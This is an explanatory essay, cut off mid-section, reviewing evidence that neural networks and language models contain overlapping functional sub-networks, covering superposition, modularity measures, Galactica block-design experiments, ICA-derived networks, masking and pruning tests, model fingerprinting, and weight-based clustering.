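# Overlapping functional sub-networks in deep neural networks, and what superposition lets them encode

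## What the claim says and which parts of a network it refers to

An artificial neural network is a computer program that chains together many simple calculations. A training algorithm gradually adjusts the strength of the links between them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody specifies what each part should do. A trained language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, can write about both pathology and fossils. This raises the question of whether different groups of its parts handle the two subjects, and how many parts those groups share.

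*On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues, 2023) applies the statistics of brain imaging to a small language model, Galactica, but its conclusion opens with a claim about neural networks in general. It describes an "emerging understanding" that these networks "are organized into overlapping functional sub-networks". According to the paper, the sub-networks can relate to different "semantic representations" and offer "a significant increase of potential information encoding". The stated mechanism is "superposition of activations across numerous network modules".

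This combines three claims. The organisation claim is that a trained network is organised into groups of parts, which each have a function and share members. The capacity claim is that adding up the activity of several groups lets the network encode much more than it otherwise could. The meaning claim is that the groups correspond to something semantic, such as a subject or a concept. Any of these can be false on its own. A network could have overlapping groups that store nothing extra, or it could store a great deal extra in patterns that don't form groups. The groups could also exist but follow, for example, a document's layout rather than its topic.

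### A network of four units

A very small network is enough to fix the vocabulary. Its input is six signals, one for each of the words red, green, blue, square, circle and triangle. A signal is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The signals feed a layer of four units, A, B, C and D. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function, which here keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. All the weights in this network are 1 or 0, and each word switches on two units:

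| Word | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four activations form the activation vector, so "red" produces (1, 1, 0, 0). A vector is an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. Its direction depends only on the proportions of its entries, so (2, 2, 0, 0) has the same direction as (1, 1, 0, 0) and twice the length. A subspace is the set of all mixtures of some chosen directions. For instance, mixing red and green in amounts r and g gives (r + g, r, g, 0).

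If the sub-network for a word is the set of units it switches on, red has {A, B} and green has {A, C}. They share one of three units, so their overlap is one third. Sub-networks can share units and still represent words with very different directions. If negative values are possible, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) use the same two units but are at right angles, so a later layer can measure either one without interference from the other.

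Ablation means switching a part off to see what the network loses. Setting B to zero damages red, circle and triangle but does not affect the other three words.

Galactica is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. That vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. Layers come in pairs. The first is an attention layer, which contains several attention heads that work in parallel and carry information from one token's stream to another's. The second is an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which resembles the four-unit example. It is a row of units with an activation function, typically four times as many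 as the stream has dimensions.

The residual stream does no processing of its own and has no privileged basis. Rotating its axes, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give a model that behaves identically. The question of which single coordinates of the stream belong to a sub-network therefore has no firm answer, because only directions and subspaces in the stream are independent of the choice of axes. It does make sense to ask which units of an MLP layer belong to a sub-network, because the activation function acts on each unit separately.

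### Three uses of the word "module"

Béna and Goodman (2021) say in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that everyone agrees modularity matters but nobody can say exactly what it means. The word could mean at least three things in the sentence from Nencka and colleagues.

PyTorch, the software library they used, calls every block of code in a model a "module", and they attached a recorder to each one. "Architectural part" is a safer name, because a designer put the block there and its existence is not evidence of what training did. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) states explicitly that recent models are modular in that they combine a few types of building block, but that it is not clear that they are modular in function.

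Network scientists mean something else, a set of units with dense connections inside and sparse connections to the rest. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses the word this way. The usual yardstick, Q, compares the number of connections inside groups with the number that random rewiring would put there. For two equal groups with every internal connection in place and a fraction p of the possible connections between them, Béna and Goodman derive

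Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 when everything connects to everything up to 1/2 when nothing crosses.

Béna and Goodman then tested whether such a cluster also has its own function. They trained pairs of 100-unit groups, each receiving its own handwritten digit, on a task that required the groups to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. At Q = 0.35, which by the formula keeps about 18 per cent of the cross-connections, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49. This is one toy task, but it is enough to show that function cannot be inferred from the wiring alone.

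The remaining meaning, a separable function, is the one the organisation claim needs. Neuroscientists test for it by double dissociation, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this test to artificial networks. Ablating one part must impair one computation and spare another, and ablating a second part must do the reverse. In the four-unit network, red and square pass because switching off {A, B} removes red and leaves square intact, while switching off {C, D} does the opposite. Red and green do not pass cleanly, because switching off {A, B} also removes half of green. The more units two groups share, the harder it is to disturb one alone, so overlap makes it harder for groups to count as functional in this sense, at least when they consist of whole units. The 2026 paper ablates subspaces instead, which may separate functions that share units.

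Other researchers define modules differently. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) defines a module as the subset of weights that a given function needs. It tests whether a network uses different subsets for very different functions and the same subset whenever a function recurs. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) uses a weaker condition, a cluster of units that function similarly, since units can respond alike without doing a separable job. This is probably the closest definition to what Nencka and colleagues measured, though their article variously describes a functional network as consisting of connections, model parameters, "neuron cohorts" or layer outputs.

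### Three uses of the word "superposition"

In physics and signal processing, superposition means adding. A red circle in the four-unit network produces the sum of the patterns for red and circle, (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 0, 1). "Superposition of activations" reads most naturally in this sense, which implies no extra capacity. Patterns add in any layer that is linear over the relevant range, whether or not the layer holds more than one would expect.

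Interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean representing more features than there are units, where a feature is some property of the input. The example also does this, since it represents six words on four units. Each word's detector adds the activations of that word's two units, subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to 0. When only one word is present, its detector outputs 1 and the other five output 0. The scheme starts to fail when a colour and a shape are present together. A green triangle gives (1, 1, 2, 0), which also activates the detector for red. A red square, a green circle and a blue triangle all give (1, 1, 1, 1), so no detector of any kind could tell them apart. Such errors are called interference, and they stay rare when few features are in use at once, a condition called sparsity.

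In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) describes the general trade-off between combining features freely and storing more of them, since both use the same activation patterns. A network with m on/off units can store only m features that combine freely. If the features never occur together, the number it can store grows exponentially with m. For example, four units have sixteen on/off patterns, enough for sixteen unrelated objects. Any figure for "increased encoding" therefore depends on how many features must be active at the same time, a condition missing from the sentence by Nencka and colleagues.

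"Superposition" also refers to running more circuits than there are units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a computation, rather than just holding a pattern for a later layer to read. Its intermediate results must stay usable despite interference at every step, so a capacity figure for stored features does not apply to circuits.

None of this follows merely from two groups sharing a unit. Unit A responds to red, green and blue because it signals that some colour is present. This is reuse, since the unit does the same job for all three. Unit B responds to red, circle and triangle, which have nothing obvious in common, and researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Even polysemantic units are weak evidence of extra capacity, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing superposition from polysemanticity.

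*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives a counterexample. A model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron that fires for two kinds of context, although it stores nothing in superposition.

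### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea of overlapping groups predates deep neural networks. In *The Organization of Behavior*, Hebb (1949) proposed that an animal that repeatedly looks at a triangle builds up three diffuse "cell-assemblies" in its brain, one for each corner. Chance anatomy determines which cells respond to each corner, so some cells must respond to more than one. Hebb called the result interference and treated it as a difficulty for his theory, not as a gain in capacity.

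Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, supplied the idea that separateness comes in degrees. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. In a table of heat flow between cubicles, the large numbers form one block per room, and the rest are small. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run only the aggregate behaviour of the others affects it. The rooms share no cubicles, although Simon allowed for one awkward case in economics, a consumption sector strongly linked to most other sectors.

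The philosopher Jerry Fodor made modules a topic in the study of mind in 1983. Béna and Goodman base their criteria for a module on his account and a later refinement of it. By these criteria, a module carries out a sub-function of a larger function, responds only to certain inputs, has restricted access to information outside itself, and can be damaged without affecting the other modules. After Fodor, Barrett and Kurzban defined a module by its functional specialisation and treated its restriction to certain inputs as a consequence, in a passage reproduced in *Allocating structure to function*.

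*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave overlap a positive role. In its scheme, each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. What a network learns about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas without extra machinery because the two patterns are similar. But if "chimpanzee" and "onion" are alternative patterns on the same units, the network can hardly represent both at once. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart therefore proposed a separate module for each role, such as one for whoever does the liking and another for the thing liked. They described the resulting representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", since patterns overlap within modules while the modules stay separate. The 2023 claim is that the sub-networks themselves overlap, which is a stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

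### What the "emerging understanding" rests on

For that evidence, Nencka and colleagues mainly cite Bricken and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic, and three earlier works. They say the Anthropic group trained networks to find "function-dedicated subnetworks of model parameters" inside transformers, which does not describe the group's work well.

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer, and within it the 512 units of the MLP. They collected eight billion activation vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder on them, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each vector x from a few items in a long list:

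x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input, which is zero for most features most of the time. Learning such a list of directions is called dictionary learning. The lists ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and the detailed analysis used one of 4,096. Many of the directions had a clear interpretation, which bears on the meaning claim, and there were far more directions than units, which bears on the capacity claim. The authors still called superposition a hypothesised phenomenon, though the results had made them more confident in it, and they took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features.

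This is much weaker evidence for the organisation claim. A feature here is a direction in the activations of one layer, not a set of parameters, and a one-layer model has no deeper layers for a sub-network to extend into. The closest the paper comes to a larger assembly is a set of loops in which one feature makes a certain token more likely and that token, once written, activates the next feature, so the features are connected through the text. The paper leaves larger-scale structure to future work.

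Most of the directions involve many units rather than a small group. Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that 4 per cent of the features each corresponded well to a single unit and another 4 per cent to between two and ten units. The remaining 92 per cent were spread densely over the layer. Treated as sets of units, most of those features would overlap almost completely, so calling them "overlapping sub-networks" would be true but barely informative.

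*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to every layer of a residual stream at once in 2021. According to Bricken and colleagues, that dictionary had fewer directions than the stream has dimensions, so it cannot show that the stream encodes more features than it has dimensions. A direction that recurs in several layers is also not a group of components that performs a function. Nencka and colleagues had to rely on their own experiment with Galactica for evidence of functional groups that span a whole model.

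## Sub-networks found by which units are active together

Neuroscientists often identify the parts of a brain involved in a task by when they are active. A volunteer lies in a scanner while a stimulus appears and disappears in blocks. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and a statistical test picks out every voxel whose signal rises and falls with the blocks. Nencka and colleagues defined sub-networks in a language model the same way. Their sub-network for pathology is the set of outputs whose average value differs reliably between text about pathology and text about other things.

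A model is in some ways easier to study than a brain. A program can record each number inside a model exactly, whereas fMRI measures neural activity only indirectly, through blood flow, and averages it over thousands of neurons in each voxel.

### The Galactica experiment

Nencka and colleagues used the 125-million-parameter version of Galactica. GPT-4 wrote 100 short prompts on each of five subjects: political science, medical imaging, palaeontology, archaeology and pathology. It also wrote six sets of 100 prompts on miscellaneous other subjects, and a language toolkit supplied 100 strings of random words.

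Each experiment alternated eleven "off" prompts with ten "on" prompts, and Galactica continued each prompt by up to ten tokens. In five experiments, the "on" prompts were about one of the subjects, such as pathology, and the "off" prompts came from a miscellaneous set. The other two were controls, one comparing random words with a miscellaneous set and the other comparing two miscellaneous sets. The team ran all seven experiments five times, with different prompts each time.

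For every generated token they saved 259,744 output values from all over the model. This gave each output a time series of up to 210 points, to which they fitted a linear model:

yₜ = b₀ + b₁xₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the output's value at token t, and xₜ is 1 in an "on" block and 0 in an "off" block. The fitted b₀ is the average value in the "off" blocks, b₁ is the "on" average minus the "off" average, and eₜ is the remainder. An output counts as active if b₁ is further from zero than expected by chance.

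With so many tests, about 13,000 outputs would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, even if none of them responded to the subject. *Go Figure* (2025) cites a well-known 2009 brain-imaging study that scanned a dead salmon to show why voxel-by-voxel tests need a correction. Nencka and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive at 0.0001, they required each output to reach a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

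Each subject produced its own set of active outputs, and the sets differed considerably in size. The overlap between subjects was generally small. It was largest for medical imaging and pathology, and palaeontology and archaeology also shared more outputs than dissimilar pairs did. The overlap was much larger when the same subject was repeated with new prompts. Few outputs passed in the controls.

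The final test used one run that the team had set aside. From the other four runs they built a template for each subject, consisting of the outputs that were active in at least three. They then scored each experiment in the remaining run against each template:

score = (template outputs active in this experiment) / (all outputs in the template)

Choosing the subject with the highest score was correct in all five cases, which guessing would achieve once in 3,125 attempts. A fixed cut-off of 70 per cent worked for four subjects but not for political science. The control templates were empty because no output was active in three of the four runs.

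### Is an active set a functional part?

The significance test treats every token as a separate observation, but tokens that follow the same prompt share context. Nencka and colleagues concede that attention may correlate successive values. Suppose an output's values at any two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. With ten tokens per prompt, the standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so 210 tokens are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The output would then pass the threshold with a difference of about 2.8 true standard errors instead of the intended 6.6. If every output had this correlation, more than a thousand of the 259,744 would pass by chance.

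This probably does not explain the main result. Chance differences between two batches of prompts would not keep selecting the same outputs when the prompts change, and the empty control templates confirm that they did not. The dependence between tokens makes the size of any one set unreliable, but the recurrence across runs looks real.

The size of the sets, and therefore their overlap, also depends partly on the number of prompts. A fixed difference between "on" and "off" becomes more statistically significant as the number of prompts grows, so a longer experiment would have found larger networks in the same model. Some of the recorded blocks of code also contain other blocks, so some values may count twice. Finally, some of the outputs are coordinates of vectors added to the residual stream, and which coordinates belong to a set depends on the choice of axes.

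A more basic problem is that subjects differ in vocabulary. The team told GPT-4 not to use any word more than ten times in a list of 100 prompts, but "fossil" could still appear in a tenth of them, alongside "bone", "extinct" and "sediment". Units that respond to particular words, or to groups of related words, would produce distinct sets for the five subjects, with the largest overlap between medical imaging and pathology, because texts in both fields mention tissue, scans and disease. The control with random words fits this reading. No output responded consistently to strings of random words, which lack the recurring vocabulary of the five subjects, even though these strings differ sharply from normal prompts in grammar and coherence.

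The held-out test doesn't separate the two readings either. Its prompts were new, but they came from the same GPT-4 lists as the prompts used to make the templates. A program that only counted words could probably identify the subject too. A comparison with an untrained Galactica would have helped, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks.

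Finally, Nencka and colleagues suggest artificial lesions as a future way to compress models, but their experiment did not switch off any part of the network. This matters because an output can track a subject without any later layer using it for that subject. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the organisation claim, that Galactica's activity contains repeatable, partly overlapping patterns that depend on the subject matter. It leaves open whether the model uses those patterns to process that subject matter.

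### Finding groups without choosing the subjects

The block design can only find networks for subjects that the experimenter thought of in advance. Brain researchers also use independent component analysis (ICA), which identifies groups from the activity itself. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to three language models in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*.

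ICA starts from a table X with one row per unit and one column per token, and splits it into two smaller tables:

X = AS

Each row of S is the time course of one hidden source, meaning its strength at every token. The corresponding column of A gives each unit's weight on that source, which is how strongly the unit follows it. Each unit's activity is therefore a weighted sum of the sources, which is superposition in the physicist's sense. To turn a source into a sub-network, the analyst keeps the units whose weights in its column exceed a threshold.

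In the four-unit network from the previous section, a series of inputs containing red in amounts r and circle in amounts c produces the activations r, r + c, 0 and c. The columns of A are (1, 1, 0, 0) for red and (0, 1, 0, 1) for circle. Unit B has a nonzero weight in both columns, so ICA allows sub-networks to overlap.

The equation alone does not determine the sources, because r + c and r − c would reproduce the same activations with a different A. ICA chooses among these solutions by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. A mixture of independent signals tends to look more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so the algorithm searches for the least bell-shaped signals it can extract.

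Liu and colleagues used a version called FastICA. It first centres the data and "whitens" them, which removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance. It then starts from a direction w and repeatedly replaces it with

E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w

rescaled to length 1, until w stops changing. Here z is a whitened data vector, E means the average over tokens, and g is a fixed curve that makes the procedure sensitive to departures from a bell shape. The analyst chooses the number of sources. In this form of ICA it can't exceed the number of units, so the method cannot provide evidence for the capacity claim, however many networks it finds.

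*Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called spatial ICA, which treats the patterns across neurons as independent, instead of the time courses. The networks then appear in S. If membership of one network is unrelated to membership of another, two networks that each contain 2 per cent of the units should share about 0.04 per cent of all units. Spatial ICA pushes overlaps towards that chance level, so we can infer little from their size about how the model is organised.

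### Ten templates in three models

Liu and colleagues studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B on four kinds of text: news, Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They ran ICA on a pool of 100 samples from each dataset to obtain ten template networks. Next they analysed another 100 samples one at a time and counted how many of the resulting networks resembled a template. A match required an overlap above 0.2, measured as shared units divided by all units in either network. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

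| Model | News | Wikipedia | Maths | Code | All matches | Templates never matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 | 2,716 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 | 648 | 1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 19 | 5 |

The threshold of 0.2 is lenient, since two networks of equal size reach it when they share only a third of their members. Red and green in the four-unit network, which overlap by one third, would count as the same network. Liu and colleagues justify the threshold by experience in neuroscience and by "subjective visual inspection". Two random sets of a few dozen units out of GPT-2's 9,216 would almost never overlap this much, so the matches in GPT-2 are not pure chance. But random sets are a weak comparison if a few units have unusually large values on every text, since those units could appear in almost any network. The matches are also not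 one to one, since GPT-2's first template has 208 matches among the Wikipedia texts, more than the number of texts.

Some templates look general and others specific. One Qwen template matches between 55 and 73 networks for each kind of text, while another matches 64 for code and none for the other kinds. GPT-2 has a template that is common in news and code but rare in Wikipedia and mathematics, a pattern that doesn't correspond to any obvious subject.

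Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to recover the pieces, and that short texts don't contain enough data to extract more. They therefore don't conclude from the last row of the table that larger models have fewer networks. They may be right. If so, the matches in ChatGLM3 should return with longer texts and more components, but the paper doesn't report that test. The three models also differ in design and training data, so comparing them can't show that size is the cause.

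The simpler alternative is that the networks in ChatGLM3 do not replicate from one text to another. The group's later pruning study gives this some support, because Liu and colleagues write there that the network a neuron belongs to can vary with the sample of text. They therefore ran the analysis on many batches of 40 samples, extracted 128 networks each time, and kept every unit that appeared in any of them. This is a sensible way to avoid deleting something important, but it gives up on a stable list of networks.

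Faulty fitting could also explain the missing matches. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that standard FastICA often fails to converge on language-model activations. With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, it met a strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers, and in 8 after every activation vector was scaled to the same length. With a thousand unscaled tokens, it also met the test in only 2. These figures don't transfer directly to the work of Liu and colleagues, who recorded MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. Still, if a network changes because the algorithm stopped early, the change isn't evidence about the model.

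The same study is good evidence that ICA can find real structure once the fit is stable. Human annotators could interpret many of the directions, which corresponded to word forms, phrase templates or the wider context. In tests of how well a few directions capture a known concept, ICA was competitive with published sparse autoencoders. However, Liu and Han interpreted each component as a direction, and their results don't validate the extra step of converting a direction into a list of member units.

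### Masking the networks

Liu and colleagues disabled the networks they found, which the Galactica experiment did not do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news articles by topic, which it did with 86.1 per cent accuracy. Masking one network of 36 units reduced this to 57.5 per cent, and masking another of 15 units reduced it to 67.5 per cent. Masking a different network of 15 units lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, as did masking the largest of the ten, with 72 units. For six of the ten networks, masking had little effect on accuracy.

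Masking all ten together left 55.6 per cent, barely worse than masking the most damaging one alone. Randomly masking 15 per cent of all units, a far larger number, left 84.9 per cent, so the selected units matter more than random ones.

The network sizes also allow a rare estimate of overlap. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 units, but Liu and colleagues say that masking all ten affects less than 2 per cent of the model's units, or fewer than 185. If both counts refer to the same ten networks, their units each belong to about two or more networks on average.

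That overlap may simply reflect coordinates with extreme values. The paper's "neurons" are the outputs of whole MLP modules, after the final matrix, not the units to which the activation function applies. GPT-2 has 9,216 of them, 768 in each of 12 layers, and each is one coordinate of what a layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. Liu and Han point out that some coordinates of transformer activations have persistently extreme values. Such coordinates could get a large weight in many components, and removing them could damage performance on almost any task. A control that masked equally extreme coordinates outside the networks would test this explanation. The random control doesn't, because it mostly removes ordinary coordinates.

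The results for the larger models also look more like general breakdown than the loss of one function. After masking, Qwen's accuracy was exactly zero on five of seven tasks, including judging whether a film review was positive. Guessing should be right about half the time on that task, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. In a summarisation example, ChatGLM3 produced strings of repeated numbers or broken phrases under most of the masks. Its largest network, with 4,016 of 114,688 units, was one of the few whose removal left a readable summary. Random masking of 15 per cent also left one, but this is a single example, and the paper gives scores for random masking only in GPT-2. None of the experiments showed a double dissociation.

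Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the units in the networks and masking all the others. With only the 1,606 units from 512 networks, GPT-2 classified news as well as the intact model did, so a fraction of the units is enough for this task. The experiment doesn't test whether the grouping matters, because it merges all the networks into one list of units before masking the rest.

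Pruning is a fairer test of whether the groups add anything, because other pruning methods score each unit separately. Liu and colleagues recorded units inside the MLP for this test, so the choice of axes is not a problem. They removed 20 per cent of Vicuna-7B, a model derived from Meta's LLaMA, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Keeping the units found by ICA gave a perplexity of 16.4, against 16.7 for FLAP, a method that scores units by how much their signals fluctuate. When they removed 30 per cent, FLAP did better, with 24.8 against 26.0 for ICA. Preserving the networks would probably help more than this if they were the model's real working parts.

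### Networks as fingerprints of a model family

The same group later used the method to test whether one model derives from another, since developers sometimes modify an open model and present it as their own. *FNF*, short for Functional Network Fingerprint (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), compares the functional networks of the two models.

Both models process the same ten Wikipedia samples, and spatial ICA extracts 64 networks from each model. The method averages the activity of each network's member units at each token to get a time course for that network. It then computes the rank correlation between every time course from one model and every time course from the other, and averages each correlation over the samples. The fingerprint score is the highest of these 4,096 (64 × 64) averages.

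The table compares LLaMA2-7B-chat with four further-trained versions of LLaMA2 and with two models, Amber and OpenLLaMA, that have the same design but were trained from scratch. "Same positions" gives the average correlation when the 64 networks of LLaMA2-7B-chat are applied to the other model, unit by unit. The last column gives the largest share of units that any two networks have in common.

| Compared model | Origin | Fingerprint score | Same positions | Largest unit overlap |
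|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese LLaMA-2 | LLaMA2 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Code Llama | LLaMA2 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Llemma | LLaMA2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA2 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Amber | from scratch | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| OpenLLaMA | from scratch | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

This table shows a clear difference between derived and separately trained models, even after heavy retraining such as Llemma's, which was trained on a further 700 billion tokens. Elsewhere the margin is narrower, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 0.46 against its smaller relative Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.38 against the unrelated LLaMA3-8B. Taking the best of 4,096 correlations also raises every score, including those for unrelated models.

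For the organisation claim, this is evidence that at least some of the networks are stable properties of a set of weights rather than artefacts of a particular fit, since they reappear when the analysis is repeated on a modified model. Their stability doesn't show what function they serve, however. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with random tokens, LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma still scored 0.74, so their best-matching networks can appear without meaningful text.

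The low fingerprint scores for Amber and OpenLLaMA are more informative. The zeros for "same positions" mean little, because nothing in training makes unit 500 of one model do the same job as unit 500 of another. The fingerprint score instead compares when networks are active, so it could detect a shared function even between networks with no units in common, such as Amber's best-matching network and its counterpart in LLaMA2-7B-chat. If the networks did jobs that any good language model needs, some networks in separately trained models should rise and fall together when the models read the same sentences, but the best correlation was only 0.30. Averaging over all the members of a network is crude, so the score could miss shared functions. On this evidence, though, the networks are more useful for identifying a particular model's weights than for identifying a job.

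### Grouping by what units affect

All of these methods group units by when they are active. A group could instead consist of units that influence the same outputs. The largest attempt so far is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, who analysed Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They scored each MLP neuron j by its estimated effect on the model's preferred next token ŷ:

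aⱼ = |hⱼ × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂hⱼ|

Here hⱼ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how much a small change in hⱼ would change the log-probability of ŷ. Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This correction prevents neurons that score highly on every prompt from joining every group, a problem the earlier studies did not address. A clustering algorithm then divided the linked neurons into communities.

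Most of the communities do much narrower jobs than "pathology". One has six neurons in six layers and favours words that begin with a vowel after "an". In an automatic classification, 42 per cent of the communities completed common phrases and only 9 per cent concerned a topic, such as football or abstract algebra. These topic communities promote the vocabulary of their subject, as the vocabulary reading of the Galactica result would also predict. In causal tests on new prompts, communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. The remaining prompts may involve larger groups of neurons, or groups that the method missed. The study provides little evidence about overlap, because each run of the clustering algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one community.

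Grouping by activity and grouping by effect would be interchangeable if units that respond to the same things also did the same things. *Clustering units in neural networks* tested this on 249 small networks that classify handwritten digits. Its "upstream" measures call two units similar if they respond alike, for instance if their activations vary together across images. The "downstream" measures call them similar if they affect the result alike. One of these uses the second derivative of the loss L, the error that training reduces:

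Sᵢⱼ = |average over images of ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

This measure is large when the effect of changing unit i depends on the value of unit j. The researchers used four such measures, each in two versions, so they clustered every hidden layer in eight ways. Each time, they chose the division into clusters that maximised the modularity score Q.

They had expected the eight divisions to agree. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families, so units that respond together do not necessarily work together. The networks were tiny and their task simple, but something similar happens with features in language models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features track particular input tokens and others push the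 model towards particular output tokens, but few do both. Input features dominate the early layers and output features the late ones. For example, amplifying one late feature makes the model write about hair, although words for hair are not what activates it most.

The disagreement in the digit networks existed before training. *Clustering units in neural networks* reports the same split in 500 untrained networks, and training slightly reduced it. The researchers also expected dropout, which switches off random units during training, to spread functions out and so lower modularity. It instead raised Q more than any other setting they tried, but hardly changed the number of clusters. The units within each cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that the signal remained available when some were off. A tight cluster of co-active units may therefore contain many versions of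 one signal rather than units with different functions.

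## Sub-networks found in the weights

Groups based on activity or effect depend on which inputs the researcher runs. The weights are the same for every input, so some researchers look there instead for sub-networks that are modular in the network-science sense, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. If a network handled pathology and palaeontology with separate machinery, the two sets of units would need to pass little information to each other, and the weights between them could be small.

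### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and two units in neighbouring layers have a link whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. A unit's degree is the total strength of its links, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its members' degrees. If the groups X₁ to Xₖ cover the whole network without overlapping, their normalised cut is

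n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ. A low value means a clean division.

Suppose units p and r feed units q and s. The links p–q and r–s each have strength 10, the link r–q has strength 1, and p and s have no link. Grouping p with q and r with s cuts only the weak link. Each group has a volume of 21, because its internal link counts at both ends and the crossing link counts once. The n-cut is 1/21 + 1/21 = 2/21, or about 0.1.

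Splitting off p alone cuts a link of strength 10 and gives 10/10 + 10/32, or about 1.3. Without the division by volume, cutting off small fragments would often score well. Splitting the graph into its two layers, {p, r} and {q, s}, cuts every link and gives 21/21 + 21/21 = 2, the worst possible score for two groups. Layers are very poor clusters by this measure because units in the same layer have no links to each other.

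The n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary. This share is about 5 per cent for the good division above. It would be about 92 per cent for twelve equal groups chosen at random if the weights were spread evenly.

Checking every possible division of a large network would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one:

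1. Compute the matrix L = I − D⁻¹A, where A contains the link strengths, D has the degrees on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every unit, and a small eigenvalue means that these numbers change little across strong links.
3. Use each unit's k numbers as its coordinates, and sort the resulting points into k compact groups with a standard algorithm called k-means.

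In the example, the first eigenvector gives all four units the same value. The second gives p, q, r and s the values 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1, so k-means groups p with q and r with s.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network, with the same weights randomly rearranged within each layer, and divided the original and each copy into twelve groups.

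The table gives averages for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Pruning here means setting the weakest weights to zero in stages, until 90 per cent are gone. The last two columns give the n-cut divided by twelve.

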